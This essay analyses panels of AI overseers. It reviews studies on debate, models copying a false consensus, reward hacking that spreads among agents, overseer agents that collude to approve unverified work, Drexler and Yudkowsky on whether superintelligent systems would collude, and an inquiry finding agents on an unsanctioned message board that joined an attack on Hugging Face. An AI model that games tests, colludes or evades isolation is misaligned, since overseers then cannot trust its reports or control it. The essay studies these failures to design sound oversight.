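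An overseer trained this way would probably raise many false alarms. The company could accept that if someone competent checked each objection, but it would then be relying on that person.

### Debate as a contest between overseers

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a form of AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems compete to win an argument before a judge who knows less than they do. The proposal depends on whether a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when a capable opponent is looking for weaknesses.

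In the database case, the judge could be the person who handles split verdicts. Someone who can't check 40,000 records might still be able to judge a specific dispute, such as whether account 17 had a payment last week.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge such contests. Its five experiments with human judges had 507 participants in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One copy argued for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

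| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People who heard from one advocate | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Hearing opposing advocates clearly helped the human judges, who gained nothing from hearing a single advocate. But they still chose the wrong one of two statements 42% of the time. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse by a margin that could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges also didn't make gains like those of the human judges.

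One of the two debaters always had to defend a falsehood. A company that copied this arrangement would have one overseer argue against every deletion, even though 999 in 1,000 deletions in the running example are harmless. Letting the second overseer agree when it finds nothing wrong would be more sensible.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that version. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The study compared this judge with one that saw only the proposer's output, using a score that gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three that improved,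 judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and didn't reject noticeably more right ones.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. The two unsuccessful combinations met neither condition. In one of them, before a critic joined, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. With only five combinations, the researchers couldn't fully separate these two conditions from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a later version that adds mathematics problems, found gains for five of eight combinations. The failures were among the weakest models.

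Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, which suggests that the contest itself added little. The critics earned nothing for winning and could agree with the proposer, so they were closer to spares than to rivals. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal unless the judge was weak. For a panel of finished models, one independent objection with checkable evidence may therefore be nearly as useful as a full debate, with less computation. The case for opposed rewards applies mostly to training, where models have time to adapt to each other.

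### A commercial team of rivals

Most companies that build panels won't train the models themselves, but they can still assign opposing roles through instructions. Isotopes AI does this in a commercial system for financial analysis. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company, describes how the system uses more than 50 AI agents. Planners decide what the result must contain before work begins, writers produce the code, and critics can reject it and send it back for another attempt. The writers and critics run on models from different providers.

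The company examined 522 customer sessions. Critics passed the first attempt in 130 and sent it back for changes in the other 392. The critics that check code and charts resolved 344 of those, and a final critic resolved seven more. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41, or 7.9% of all sessions, so the company reports a 92.1% success rate.

This measures user approval more than accuracy, because a session counts as a success even if the user accepts a wrong total. The paper also treats the 392 sessions as containing errors because a critic objected, although it acknowledges that it couldn't measure how often critics rejected good work. If some of those first attempts were fine, the figures overstate how many errors the critics corrected.

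The paper multiplies the failure rates of its successive layers of critics, gets 7.8% and notes that this matches the 7.9% that users rejected. But the two figures would match whether or not the layers were independent, because the rates are 392/522, 48/392 and 41/48, and their product has to be 41/522.

The researchers also directly compared a single agent with the team on one task, which was to match nine invoices with an expense report and find a $40 discrepancy. The single agent found it in 6 of 10 attempts and the team in 18 of 20. When the researchers asked the single agent to check five of its correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones. The team's advantage is plausible, but with so few attempts, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 14% of the time.

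Even a firm result wouldn't show that rivalry was the cause. The team had more agents, more attempts and its own software for handling data, and the company did not test a version in which the critics used the writers' model. The critics also weren't competing with one another. Each checked something different, so Vijayaraghavan and colleagues never saw one critic approve what another rejected. The critics were specialists who divided the work, with little of the duplication that a panel of overseers has.

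Repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of what customers paid in the 392 sessions, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. That might be reasonable for accounts that go to a regulator. A company would need to know the critics' false-alarm rate to tell how much of that money bought better work.

### Competing developers as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models even though they were commercial rivals. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month that the results came out, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service.

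OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and each relaxed some safeguards outside its models so the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a system's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions meant to provoke false statements, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

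PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. Anthropic also found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in how they responded to attempts at misuse.

OpenAI got some new information from the exchange because Anthropic tested situations that OpenAI's own tests did not emphasise, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. Neither company set out to count the flaws that one had missed and the other had caught, which would show how much a second tester adds.

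A rival's tests can also fit the model poorly. OpenAI built one set from conversations in which human testers had misled OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, but the conversations were not designed to find Claude's weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. If a tester had a commercial reason not to recheck its results, an error like that could easily be mistaken for a real fault in the model.

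OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement and with notice, so the exercise can't show what they would find if each gained by exposing the other. Competition might make them search harder, but it might also make them exaggerate their findings or go easy on each other to avoid retaliation. Anthropic, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, expects such closely coordinated tests to be "a small part" of its safety evaluations.

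## How overseers lose their independence through imitation and collusion

Models from different companies share many errors even without contact, and contact can add more. An overseer that sees other overseers' verdicts may copy them. Overseers that interact repeatedly may also collude, which means coordinating against the aims of the company that relies on them.

### Following the others

Suppose the three database overseers answer one after another, and each can read the earlier answers. Under the any-alarm rule, a copied alarm changes nothing, because the first alarm has already held the deletion. Copied approvals do matter. If an overseer that has seen only approvals copies them with probability *c*, and otherwise judges for itself with a 10% miss rate, the panel misses a harmful deletion with probability

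0.1 × (*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*))².

| Chance of copying an approval | Harmful deletions missed, of 1,000 | Harmless deletions stopped, of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | about 142,500 |
| 10% | about 4 | about 133,400 |
| 25% | about 11 | about 119,800 |
| 50% | about 30 | about 96,800 |

At 50%, the panel misses as many harmful deletions as it would with a 3% blind spot, even though its members share no blind spot. The company would also see far fewer false alarms and might mistake that for an improvement.

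An overseer can end up copying others by following its instructions correctly. With the error rates used so far, when an overseer working alone flags a deletion, the chance that the deletion is harmful is 1.8%. If another overseer has already approved it, the chance falls to about 1 in 530, and if two have, to about 1 in 5,000. Suppose the company tells each overseer to object when the chance of harm is above 1%. An overseer working alone would report its suspicion, but one that had seen a single approval should keep quiet. No overseer would then object after the first had approved, so the panel would miss 100 in 1,000 harmful deletions, the same as its first member alone.

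Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested how easily a false consensus sways real models. In 22,500 trials, they asked three models to find an ID number by following a chain of three facts through jumbled system logs. The prompt always included a wrong ID, presented as an unverified guess. In some trials they mentioned no peers, and in others they said that one other AI system would check the answer, without giving that system's opinion. In the rest they said that two, three or five named systems had already agreed on the wrong ID. None of these peers existed. Text from three benchmarks served as background.

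| Model and background text | No peers | One peer, no opinion given | Two peers agree on the wrong ID | Five peers agree on the wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
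| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. The wrong ID was in the prompt all along, so the fall from 100% to 43% came from the claim that others had endorsed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely adopted the wrong ID, with or without peers. On the SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 often cited most of the evidence for the right ID in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one. An overseer that behaved this way would find the live accounts and still approve the deletion.

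Choosing peers from other companies was not a reliable protection. On the GAIA text, Gemini was right 64% of the time when the five peers were all Gemini models and 80% when they were all GPT models. GPT-5.4 also did worse with peers from its own family on the SWE-bench text, but better on the GAIA text. Reversing the order in which the prompt named two peers changed accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

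These trials measure only the harm that imitation can do, because the imaginary peers were always wrong. Real overseers are usually right, so following them would often correct a mistake. But a company adds a third overseer mainly for the cases that the first two get wrong, and those are the cases Shehata and Li simulated.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can copy one another's conduct as well as their answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included one faulty test that every correct program fails. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

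Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

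Part of this came from agents learning how the principal graded the work, rather than what their teammates did. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat and learn how to do it from the code they copy.

The second explanation would account for why cheats spread even after they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but 34% of the agents that then saw it there cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%.

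Vaid's agents were doing the work, not checking it, so the results apply most directly to the agent that proposes deletions. But overseers who can see past verdicts are in a similar position. If they see in their shared log that a colleague approved deletions without opening the sample of records, and that the company accepted those approvals, they learn a shortcut that the company appears to permit.

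Some models resisted, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A principal should therefore test the exact models and arrangement it plans to use.

### Sealed verdicts

The simplest protection against imitation is to seal the verdicts, as the original database panel did, so that no overseer sees another's answer before submitting its own. Shehata and Li's trials suggest that this removes most of the pressure, because a peer with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the Multi-Challenge text, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those trials, so imitation wasn't the main cause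 of the fall, and sealing might not prevent it.

Besides sealing the current vote, the company should keep the overseers from seeing a log of one another's past verdicts, and keep the agent that proposes a deletion from telling one overseer that another has cleared it. The company might also save money by asking one overseer at a time and stopping at the first alarm, but then an overseer that knows this procedure, and knows it is second in line, can infer that the first one approved. Asking all three at once prevents this.

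An agent's memory of earlier cases also affects whether it cheats. When Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each case with a fresh overseer therefore seems to remove most of the influence of earlier cases.

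Sealing also blocks useful messages. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest teammate had posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. The warning had to come early, because once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite it, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

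How much a database panel would lose depends on its combining rule. Suppose one overseer notices that account 17 made a payment last week. Under the any-alarm rule, its objection alone stops the deletion. Under the majority rule, two overseers that missed the payment can outvote it.

A second round could recover some of this benefit. After the sealed vote, the overseers would read one another's evidence, and each could change an approval to an alarm but not the reverse. This round can't add misses under any of the combining rules, but it can add false alarms, for instance when a persuasive but mistaken overseer convinces the others. The company would therefore want to measure how many harmless deletions the second round stopped.

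### Conditions for collusion

Sealed verdicts offer less protection if the overseers are pursuing the same wrong outcome, as when two agencies that don't want to carry out a programme agree to obstruct it. Some AI researchers have concluded that a panel of very capable AI systems would be useless because its members would collude.

Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that designers can prevent collusion. The essay restates a proposal from an earlier technical report on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

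| | Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion works without full participation | Collusion fails unless every system joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
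| Repetition | Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with little to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Every system knows these circumstances | The systems lack shared knowledge of them |

Drexler thinks ordinary engineering already favours the right-hand column. Developers have good reasons to use competing systems that propose different answers, varied critics to find faults, and fixed models that carry nothing over between questions.

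The combining rule largely determines what one defector can do. Suppose each of three overseers has an independent 50% chance of joining a scheme to pass a harmful deletion. Under the any-alarm rule, all three must join, so the scheme succeeds 12.5% of the time. Under the majority rule, two must join, and it succeeds 50% of the time. If only a unanimous panel can stop a deletion, one is enough, and it succeeds 87.5% of the time. With five overseers, the success rate falls to about 3% under the any-alarm rule but stays at 50% under the majority rule. Copies of one model would probably all join or all refuse, so they should count as one overseer in this calculation.

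This is why Drexler writes that any one of several diverse critics might disrupt a deception. But a critic's alarm helps only if someone acts on it. In the running example, a lone alarm is right about one time in 5,000, and a company that has seen thousands of false ones may have stopped reading them. Colluding overseers wouldn't need to silence an honest one if the company already ignores it. An honest critic is much more useful if it can point to evidence the company can check, such as the payment on account 17.

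### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected to an earlier version of this argument. He asks the reader to imagine 20 systems far more intelligent than people, all of which would do better by cooperating with one another than by betraying one another. He thinks it is hubris to expect that people could set things up so that the systems choose betrayal.

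The systems don't need to share goals to collude. Two systems with different goals might both prefer to take an even chance of getting their way rather than let people switch them both off. Only systems with directly opposed goals would have nothing to gain from a deal, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can give goals that precise to systems trained the way today's are. He also expects that such systems could work out how the others think, but that people couldn't do so well enough to join the bargain. If people did understand the systems that well, he adds, they wouldn't need an elaborate panel, because they could negotiate with a single system or build one they knew would cooperate.

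Drexler replied that this didn't address his proposal. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that fails doesn't refute him. He asked people who consider collusion inevitable to state their assumptions, as Paul Christiano had before him. He also rejected the picture of 20 minds with lasting goals. In his view, a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent that pursues goals in the world, and language models already show that a system can contain a great deal of knowledge without having goals of its own.

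Suppose successful collusion is worth five times as much to an overseer as honest work, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and one refusal makes the attempt fail. Joining is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others join is above 20%. With one partner, that partner must be more than 20% likely to join. If the others decide independently, each must be more than about 45% likely to join in a panel of three, and more than about 92% likely in a group of 20.

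Drexler's conditions are meant to keep that confidence low. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent systems to predict one another so well that each is nearly certain what the others will do, in which case adding more systems adds little safety. If Drexler is right that the systems need not have goals beyond the task, they have nothing to gain from colluding. Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about the inputs to the calculation, so it can't settle which of them is right.

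Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagree about which systems matter. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate but doubts that they could protect people from the stronger ones that would soon follow. He would also rather not build systems that have to think about deception, as overseers must do to watch for one another's tricks. Drexler thinks that systems limited to bounded tasks could help people plan and build defences before the stronger ones arrive.

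Drexler's argument also depends on designers being able to enforce the limits they choose. In July 2026, an inquiry by staff of the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also found that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

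### How collusion starts without a plan

Experiments in 2026 show that much less capable systems can engage in something like collusion without lasting goals or any plan. Several build on a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Over ten rounds, two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. But the log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule permits only rejection. In 93.6% of games, across ten models, both agents at some point accepted each other's work anyway.

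*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the feedback. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. The model in the study did its tasks correctly about 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule to reject work with a missing log was told it was wrong in about 87% of rounds. By the fourth round, one agent had written itself a note not to reject such work automatically.

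"Collusion" is a strong word for what the agents did, because they were approving mostly good work under a rule they had no way to satisfy. But any overseer that a company grades by outcomes would face the same pressure to approve, since nearly all deletions are harmless.

Luo and colleagues calculated how large a penalty would have to be to remove this incentive. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty *λ* for accepting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unread still pays better than rejecting it whenever

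*λ* < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when *p* = 0.87, and it has to be almost 2,000 for the database panel, where *p* = 0.999. The temptation to stop checking the agent that proposes the deletions therefore grows as that agent gets better.

Their alternative was to reward the evidence instead of the outcome. During training, an agent that had received the full log earned 1 for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log earned nothing for rejecting and lost 1 for accepting, even if the work was good. Training cut one open model's collusion from 65.0% of rounds to 1.0%, with no detectable loss in its own work. When the log could be sent, acceptances backed by the full log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of its verdicts, so the model had not simply learned to reject everything. The method needs an automatic way to check whether an overseer had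 the evidence, which is easy for a log and harder for a judgement about whether 40,000 accounts are duplicates.

### What ends it

A company that discovers collusion will probably try to remove the reward for it or replace one of the overseers. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both, using the same game and three models. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had accepted each other's unverified work twice, then saved each pair's history and resumed it under different conditions.

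| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

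The percentages are the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work. Removing the reward was not enough, because the agents could still read a history in which accepting had been right. A penalty worked well for only one model, when combined with an explanation.

If the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance because the newcomer always followed the rule. But the agent that stayed kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer usually began accepting unverified work too. Collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 games where the newcomer and its partner were different models.

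That is a problem for a company that relies on rival brands to prevent collusion, and it qualifies Drexler's condition about diversity. The experiment supports his conditions about repetition and shared history much more strongly. Wiping both memories restored the original behaviour in every pair, but only while the reward was off. When the reward was turned back on, some fresh pairs began colluding again, including all the DeepSeek pairs, which did so within four rounds.

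The most effective repair was to remove the limit on messages, so that complete logs could get through and the agents could do their job properly. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory of colluding never accepted it. For the database company, giving overseers the records they need may prevent more collusion than punishing them for approving work without those records.

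### Rules, rewards and monitoring

Penalties reduced collusion more effectively than a written ban in a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI-run firms, some using models from different companies, choose how much of several goods to produce. Without intervention, the firms colluded severely in 50% of runs by dividing the market between them. Banning collusion in their instructions did not reliably reduce it. When the researchers added a system that published its rules, looked for evidence of collusion and enforced sanctions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

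This may be consistent with Cahyono's results, because the firms knew in advance what would bring a sanction, while most of Cahyono's agents ignored an unexplained penalty. The tasks also differ too much for a reliable comparison. Firms that divide a market gain at their customers' expense, whereas overseers that approve each other's work too easily may only be avoiding effort or bad scores.

Another approach is to reward agents that report collusion and penalize the others, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose for groups of robots in *Breaking the Secret*. Suppose that a colluder gains 15 by reporting. If it keeps quiet, it gains 10 when nobody else reports and loses 20 when somebody does. Each colluder therefore does better by reporting, whatever it expects the others to do, which makes the group as sensitive to one defector as Drexler recommends.

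In simulations and tests with real robots, Liu and colleagues restored performance to about the level of groups that didn't collude. Their agents put down a deposit with each report and lost it if the report was false. This discourages agents from inventing faults, a common problem when critics are rewarded for objections. The scheme assumes an honest manager that can tell true reports from false ones, and agents that act to maximise their payoff. Language models may not respond to such incentives unless trained or instructed to.

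*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents their behaviour or reasoning would be monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, agents told that their reasoning would be monitored colluded significantly more, though their written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before.

Actual monitoring is more promising, provided it covers actions as well as messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel and compared them with teams that had only a public one. Without being told to collude, the pair gained some advantage over its teammates in 11 of 19 models, but a judge that read the messages saw clearly more collusion in only two. The 11 is weak evidence that models collude unprompted, because the researchers counted any advantage above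 zero, and coin tosses would produce 11 or more out of 19 about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own reward, it gained an advantage in 15 of 19 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Some agents in *COLOSSEUM* also planned in their messages to collude but didn't act on the plan, so a monitor that reads only messages can raise false alarms as well as miss real collusion. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion. For the database company, checking claims would mean comparing the overseers' reports on the accounts with the accounts themselves.

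Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest giving this monitoring to separate AI overseers that have no stake in the other systems' rewards. That would remove one incentive to collude, but the new overseers could still miss the same errors as the panel or start copying its verdicts.

Some researchers have tried to detect collusion from a model's internal activity, which might reveal a scheme that never appears in its messages. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found that such detectors responded to the instruction to collude, not to the model's decision to do so. Such a detector can score well in a laboratory, where researchers tell the models to collude, and still miss overseers that drift into collusion because approving has always been rewarded.

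## Why each overseer may do less when others share the job

Sealed verdicts stop overseers from copying one another, but each overseer may still know the others exist. If it expects two more systems to check the same deletion, it may look at fewer of the records. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can happen without contact or agreement between the overseers.

### Sagan's guards

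After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear power plants and weapons facilities. Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure.

Sagan named three ways redundancy can backfire. An added part can cause a failure that disables all the others too. People who share a job can each do less of it, which he called social shirking. And an organisation that feels better protected can take more risks, which is overcompensation.

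He uses aircraft engines to show how an added part can do harm, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are of a kind, such as fires, that destroys the other engines too. If each engine has a small probability *p* of failing, the probability of losing all power is *p* with one engine, about 0.8*p* with two and about 1.2*p* with three. The risk rises with the third engine because there are more engines that could catch fire. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

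Sagan thought that engineers had neglected shirking because their spare parts are inanimate and unaware of one another. Guards know how many colleagues they have. To show what this could do, he assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. With *n* guards, each is then effective with probability

*e* = 0.75 − 0.15(*n* − 1),

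and if one effective guard is enough, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Two guards are 60% effective each and 84% effective together. That is the peak. A third guard lowers the total slightly, five guards do much worse than one, and six are useless.

### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He kept the lone guard's effectiveness at 75% but changed how it declines as guards are added. If each addition multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards. He also tried a multiplier of 0.95, and a model in which guards start at 10% and become 1.2 times as effective with each addition until there are ten.

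| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 | Each multiplies by 1.2, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | 99.8% | 99% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, a force has to reach 14 guards before it does worse than one guard alone. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are worth nothing. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, since a large force can also reassure people. More importantly, Bunn points out that nobody had published data on the real curve, so neither he nor Sagan could say where it peaks.

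Bunn also gave reasons why guards might become more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if they had more colleagues. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, so that a traitor can't act alone.

Neither reason carries over well to the database panel. Unlike a guard, who can't defend a power plant alone, an overseer can read the whole request by itself. The engineer George Apostolakis made a related objection to Sagan, doubting that extra guards count as redundancy if no single guard can do the job. An AI panel is closer to the kind of redundancy Landau had in mind, so it has more to lose from shirking than a guard force does, and it gains less from extra members.

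Adding overseers can also leave each one less able to do the job, regardless of its attitude. Bunn reports evidence that some plants met new security orders after 2001 by making existing guards work longer hours and by hiring new ones hastily, with weaker background checks and less training. Dividing one AI overseer's computing budget among three would similarly make each less effective, even if none had information about the others.

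### How much shirking a panel can absorb

Enough shirking by overseers would cancel the benefit of a panel. Suppose that a single overseer misses 10% of harmful deletions, and that any alarm stops a deletion. If errors are independent, a panel of *n* does no better than that overseer once each member's miss rate rises to the *n*th root of 10%, which is 32% for a panel of two, 46% for three and 63% for five. If all three members of a panel miss the same 3% of harmful deletions, the limit for that panel falls to about 43%.

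An overseer would therefore have to become more than four times as careless before a panel of three was worse than one overseer. Whether it would go that far depends on what effort costs. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked this out for a team whose members all suffer a penalty *B* if an error gets past everyone. Each member chooses a miss rate *m* and pays a cost *c*(*m*), which rises as *m* falls. If errors occur with probability *q*, each member of a team of *n* keeps reducing its miss rate until

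*q* *m*ⁿ⁻¹ *B* = −*c*′(*m*),

where the left side is the expected benefit of a little more care and the right side is its cost. Adding members makes the left side smaller, so everyone relaxes. The whole team still becomes more reliable if

*m* *c*″(*m*) / |*c*′(*m*)| > 1.

For a member to relax only slightly, the effort required for extra care has to rise steeply as its miss rate falls. A small relaxation then saves most of that effort, so the member gains little by relaxing further.

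If every halving of the miss rate takes the same effort, the ratio is exactly 1 and the team's joint miss rate stays at 10% however many members join. Adding members lowers the joint miss rate if each halving takes twice as much effort as the one before. The last row below uses the overseers from the earlier free-riding example, who catch 90% when working alone.

| Cost of care | Two overseers: each misses | Both miss | Three overseers: each misses | All three miss |
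|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every halving of the miss rate costs the same | 32% | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| Each halving costs twice as much as the last | 22% | 4.6% | 32% | 3.2% |
| Half the square of the share caught | 53% | 28% | 64% | 26% |

Cheng's condition shows that a panel can be better even when its members shirk, so evidence that overseers do less when others share the job isn't enough to reject the design. The condition doesn't determine which row describes an AI system.

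### A simulation of hiring more guards

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) builds Sagan's three routes into a computer simulation. An earlier version, which gives the full equations, starts with eight guards at facilities that need ten. Managers keep hiring guards while the security they perceive falls short of the security they want.

In this simulation, shirking wastes guards but doesn't by itself prevent the managers from reaching their target. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% of normal when there are 20% more guards than needed, to 60% when there are 50% more, and to a minimum of 55% when there are at least twice as many. Under these assumptions, about 17 guards do as much as ten fully effective ones.

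By the same figures, adding only a few guards can weaken the force. Twelve guards at 70% do the work of 8.4, and 15 at 60% do the work of nine, both less than the original ten. The managers in the simulation get past this dip only because they keep hiring, and a company that stops at two or three overseers might not get past it.

Ghaffarzadegan found that shirking did more damage when combined with the risk of infiltration. Any guard could be an infiltrator, so if shirking leads managers to hire more guards, terrorists get more chances to place someone inside. Security then rose for a while but fell again before it reached the target. The remedy in the simulation was to increase managers' ability to supervise guards along with the number of guards. For the database company, that would mean adding an overseer only if the company also has the time and test cases to check that overseer's performance.

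The simulation assumes that guards shirk, so none of this is evidence that real guards do. Its effectiveness values are not measurements either.

### Two pilots and a hundred reviewers

According to Ghaffarzadegan, Carroll's *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004) argued that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes an accident in which a second pilot gave that kind of reassurance without making a second check. In April 1994, two American F-15s patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board.

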